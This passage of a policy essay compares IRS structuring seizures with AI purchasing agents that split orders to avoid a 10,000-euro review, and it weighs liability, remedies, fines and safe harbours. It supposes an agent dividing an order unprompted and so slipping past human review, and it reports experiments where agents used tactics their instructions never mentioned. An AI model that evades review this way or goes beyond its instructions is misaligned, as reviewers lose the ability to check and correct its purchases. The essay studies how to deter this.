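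TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined a random sample of 306 of the 431 investigations in which the IRS made civil seizures mainly for structuring in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. The auditors could establish the source of the money in 278. In 252 of these, or 91 percent, they found no sign that the money came from a crime or was involved in one. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, there was no evidence of any offence except the alleged structuring, and the government kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners ran cash businesses, such as restaurants and petrol stations.

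The standard of proof rose as a case went on. To seize an account, investigators needed a warrant based on probable cause. To keep the money, the government had to show that the owner more likely than not (by a "preponderance of the evidence") had structured transactions, knew of the bank's duty to report and intended to evade it. A criminal conviction would have required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

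A list of deposits is good evidence of the first of those elements but much weaker evidence of what the owner knew or intended. Yet the IRS relied mainly on deposit patterns for its warrants, and 210 of the 229 interviews that the auditors examined took place after the seizure, so the judges had signed the warrants without hearing the owners' side. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that limited the amount of cash, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the investigators had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners took a case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

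The 91 percent is not an error rate. In 141 of the 229 interviews, owners said they knew about the form and had deliberately stayed below $10,000. Many of them had probably broken the law as Congress wrote it, as the IRS argued in its reply. TIGTA accepted that the law allowed such seizures, but objected that the IRS had set up the programme to disrupt criminal enterprises and was mostly taking money from people who had avoided a form.

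Even the auditors found purpose hard to judge. They accepted wanting to avoid the "hassle" of filling out forms as a reasonable explanation, although avoiding the form is very close to what the statute prohibits.

Money may also have influenced the choice of cases. Agencies that helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80 percent of the proceeds. By September 2015 they had been granted $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases since fiscal year 2012. An AI regulator that kept its own fines would have a similar reason to prefer easy cases to important ones.

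The Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes* describes two cases from the point of view of the owners, whom the institute represented. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. The Hirsch brothers supplied convenience stores on Long Island and lost access to more than $446,000. Prosecutors charged none of them with a crime, and all eventually got their money back.

The IRS changed its policy in October 2014, and Congress made the change permanent in 2019. Under *Title 31* of the U.S. Code, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another offence. The IRS must try to notify owners within 30 days. An owner who then asks for a hearing gets the money back unless a court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. The Institute for Justice calculates that structuring fell from more than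 25 percent of IRS seizures in 2012 to half a percent in 2019. These limits apply only to the IRS, and structuring lawful money is still a crime.

An authority that finds a split purchase can make either of the IRS's mistakes. It can ignore a good explanation, or it can punish a real split far more severely than the harm justifies. If the company needed the machines and paid a fair price, a reviewer would probably have approved them, and the harm is one missed review. If the split hid a bribe paid by the supplier, the harm is much greater.

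Harmless splits should still be penalized, because nobody knows before a review which purchases are harmful, and a company penalized only for the harmful ones could gamble on its own judgment. But the penalty for splitting alone should reflect the cost and importance of the missed review, and the value of the purchase is a poor guide to those.

### When nobody told the agent to split

Ratzlaf went to many banks to avoid having his transactions reported. But when an agent told only to get the equipment by Friday places five small orders because they go through faster, no person intended to avoid the review. An effect test still applies, but it is unclear whose purpose a purpose test should examine.

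One answer is to attribute whatever the agent does to the company that deployed it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that existing law already does much of this. US statutes recognise contracts that software makes without human review, and a company that gives an agent a broad mandate generally bears the risk of how the agent carries it out. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, add that replacing a person with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. Courts are unlikely to let a company blame its software. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2025).

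This makes the five orders the company's, but it does not supply a reason for splitting them. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on five factors: how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was and how risky the setting was. They support this with two experiments. In 50 trials, agents that failed repeatedly usually changed their method, and they kept to the original objective. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents proposed terms and used tactics that their instructions had not mentioned. Gervais and Nay conclude only that this behaviour resembles what courts treat as evidence of intent in people, not that the agents had minds.

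An agent's persistence in trying to get the equipment is weak evidence that it split the order to avoid review, because it would be equally persistent if it had chosen small orders for quick delivery. A controller could learn more by running the same task again without the review threshold, which isn't possible with a human buyer's decision. If the agent still places five orders, the review was probably not the reason. The controller would need to repeat the test, because an agent may act differently from one run to the next.

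Ayres and Balkin avoid the question by presuming that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. But a missed review is a foreseeable consequence of almost any split, so their presumption turns a purpose test into something close to an effect test. They defend objective standards by arguing that programs have no liberty to protect and that the law cannot frighten them out of speaking. That is true of programs, but a person who could be fined or imprisoned does have liberty to protect. Their presumption is therefore easier to accept for deciding whether a purchase needs review than for deciding whether to punish a manager.

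An authority could instead ask what the company knew or should have known. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that negligence is hard to apply to users of AI agents because it depends on foreseeability, but that the steps needed to complete an assigned task may well be foreseeable. Dividing an order is such a step if small orders are faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers know or ought to know about this kind of harm because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions.

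Gervais and Nay distinguish negligence, where a reasonable person would have seen the risk, from recklessness, where the deployer saw it and went ahead. They would also let courts infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to test a system in a high-risk setting. Under this approach, an agent's first unprompted split may surprise the company, but if a controller reports it and the agent does the same thing a month later, the company can hardly call the second split unforeseeable.

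One employee of the company may know that the agent prefers small orders, and another may know that orders below 10,000 euros skip review. An article in the NYU Journal of Law & Business notes that courts have combined what employees know to attribute awareness to a firm, and suggests extending the idea to a firm's AI systems. Combining knowledge this way seems fair for a minor breach, since only the company could put the two facts together. It is a weaker basis for a criminal conviction, because the company could be convicted even if no individual understood what was happening.

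The third possibility is aggregation without fault, as in the US rule for banks. This fits the unprompted split best, because the review is needed just as much when no one planned to avoid it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Lior that goes further and imposes strict liability for harm, which could fall on several parties, including the developer and the deployer. Strict liability for the cost of a late review is a small burden, but strict liability for a large fine would treat a company that had tested its agent carefully like one that had not tested it at all.

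Finally, the provider could be responsible for the agent's design. Ayres and Balkin compare a risky AI program to a defective product, for which courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. *Law-Following AI* argues for designing agents to obey human laws. A provider that taught its agent to add up related orders would solve the problem for every customer. However, the provider may not know that this company's threshold is 10,000 euros. The provider can reasonably be held responsible for whether the agent can follow a threshold, and the company for entering the right one.

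Agency law doesn't yet divide responsibility this clearly. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" behind AI agents, but should be adapted rather than abandoned. The EU has no special liability regime either. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but announced its withdrawal in February 2025 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

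Without a clear rule, blame may fall on whichever person is closest to the event. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving test car, after which prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver. In the purchasing example, the equivalent would be a clerk who signed for the deliveries but had no say in how the agent placed its orders.

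### Choosing a remedy

The easier a remedy is to undo, the less an authority should have to prove before using it.

| Remedy | Reasonable proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Late review of the whole purchase | The orders belong together | Cannot prevent what has already happened |
| Reversal | The same, and no innocent party bears the loss | Many actions cannot be undone |
| Fine | The company intended the split, or should have prevented it | Becomes a cost of business if it is too low |
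| Suspension or loss of certification | Repeated or deliberate splitting | Also stops harmless purchases |
| Criminal conviction | Deliberate avoidance, beyond reasonable doubt | Slow, and hard to apply when an agent made the choice |

A late review treats the five orders as the single purchase they should have been. If the controller notices the split after the second order, a human can still refuse the other three machines. After the fifth, the reviewer can check whether the price was inflated and correct the agent's settings.

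Reversal could hurt the supplier, who may have delivered five machines in good faith. The company's agent appeared to have authority to order them, and Gervais and Nay argue that a company should not escape such a contract by saying that its AI went too far. Cancellation works for orders that the supplier has not yet filled, or when the supplier helped to arrange the split. Inside a company, staff can reverse some actions, such as deleting records that have a backup, but not others, such as sending a message.

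A fine has to allow for the chance that nobody notices the split. With a fine added to the earlier formula, splitting pays when

(n − 1) × c + q × F < R

where n is the number of orders, c the cost of each extra order, q the chance of detection, F the fine and R the cost of the review. Suppose an extra order costs 20 euros, a review costs 500, and the authority detects one split in ten. The four extra orders cost 80 euros, so the fine must be more than 4,200 euros to make splitting unprofitable. A late review alone would not be enough, because it adds an expected cost of only 50 euros.

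That calculation assumes someone is weighing the costs. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. A fine can still influence the people who choose and configure the agent, but only if they could have prevented the split. Similarly, the AI Act's fines for misclassified systems apply to providers that meant to circumvent the rules or failed to correct the problem in time.

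Losing its certificate would stop the agent from buying anything, including printer paper, and could cost the company far more than a fine. A milder sanction is to lower the threshold temporarily, for example to 2,000 euros for three months. Either measure has to apply to the company, not to one copy of the agent. A suspension before a hearing would repeat the error of the IRS seizures, so the company should get the quick notice and hearing that Congress gave account holders in 2019.

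Gervais and Nay see criminal law as a backstop, aimed at people who knowingly expose others to serious and unjustifiable danger. Splitting doses of a medicine to avoid a safety check might meet that standard, but missing a review of packing machines rarely does.

### Safe harbours and advance rulings

A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which a party knows it will not be penalised. Ayres and Balkin propose something similar for copyright: a court would ask whether an AI company had put enough effort into reducing the risk of infringement, instead of judging each output separately. A purchasing rule could likewise excuse a company from fines if it tested its agent for order splitting, linked orders that came from the same instruction and acted promptly on alarms, though the purchase would still have to be reviewed late.

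Safe harbours based on effort can end up requiring only paperwork. Wedbush's president certified the firm's controls relying on a report that did not mention the relevant rule. An authority should therefore rerun some of the tests itself, which is easier with software than with a sales team.

A numerical safe harbour, such as one for orders more than 30 days apart, gives more certainty but is easier to exploit. A casino official accurately told Ratzlaf about the $10,000 limit, and Ratzlaf used that information to plan his trip to the banks.

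Advance rulings carry the same risk, but the authority can reduce it by choosing which questions to answer. A company might ask whether its supplier's insistence on separate orders counts as an objective reason. The answer helps only companies that have such a supplier, and they can prove it with the supplier's terms. But if a company asks how many days it must leave between orders, the answer helps anyone who wants to avoid a review.

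A ruling should protect a company only while the facts it disclosed remain true, and it should expire after a year or two because suppliers and software change. The authority should publish its rulings without company names, so that a small firm does not have to pay a lawyer to learn what a larger competitor already knows. Some companies will copy the form of an approved arrangement without having the reason behind it, so the authority can require any company that relies on a published ruling to keep evidence that the same reason applied to its own orders.
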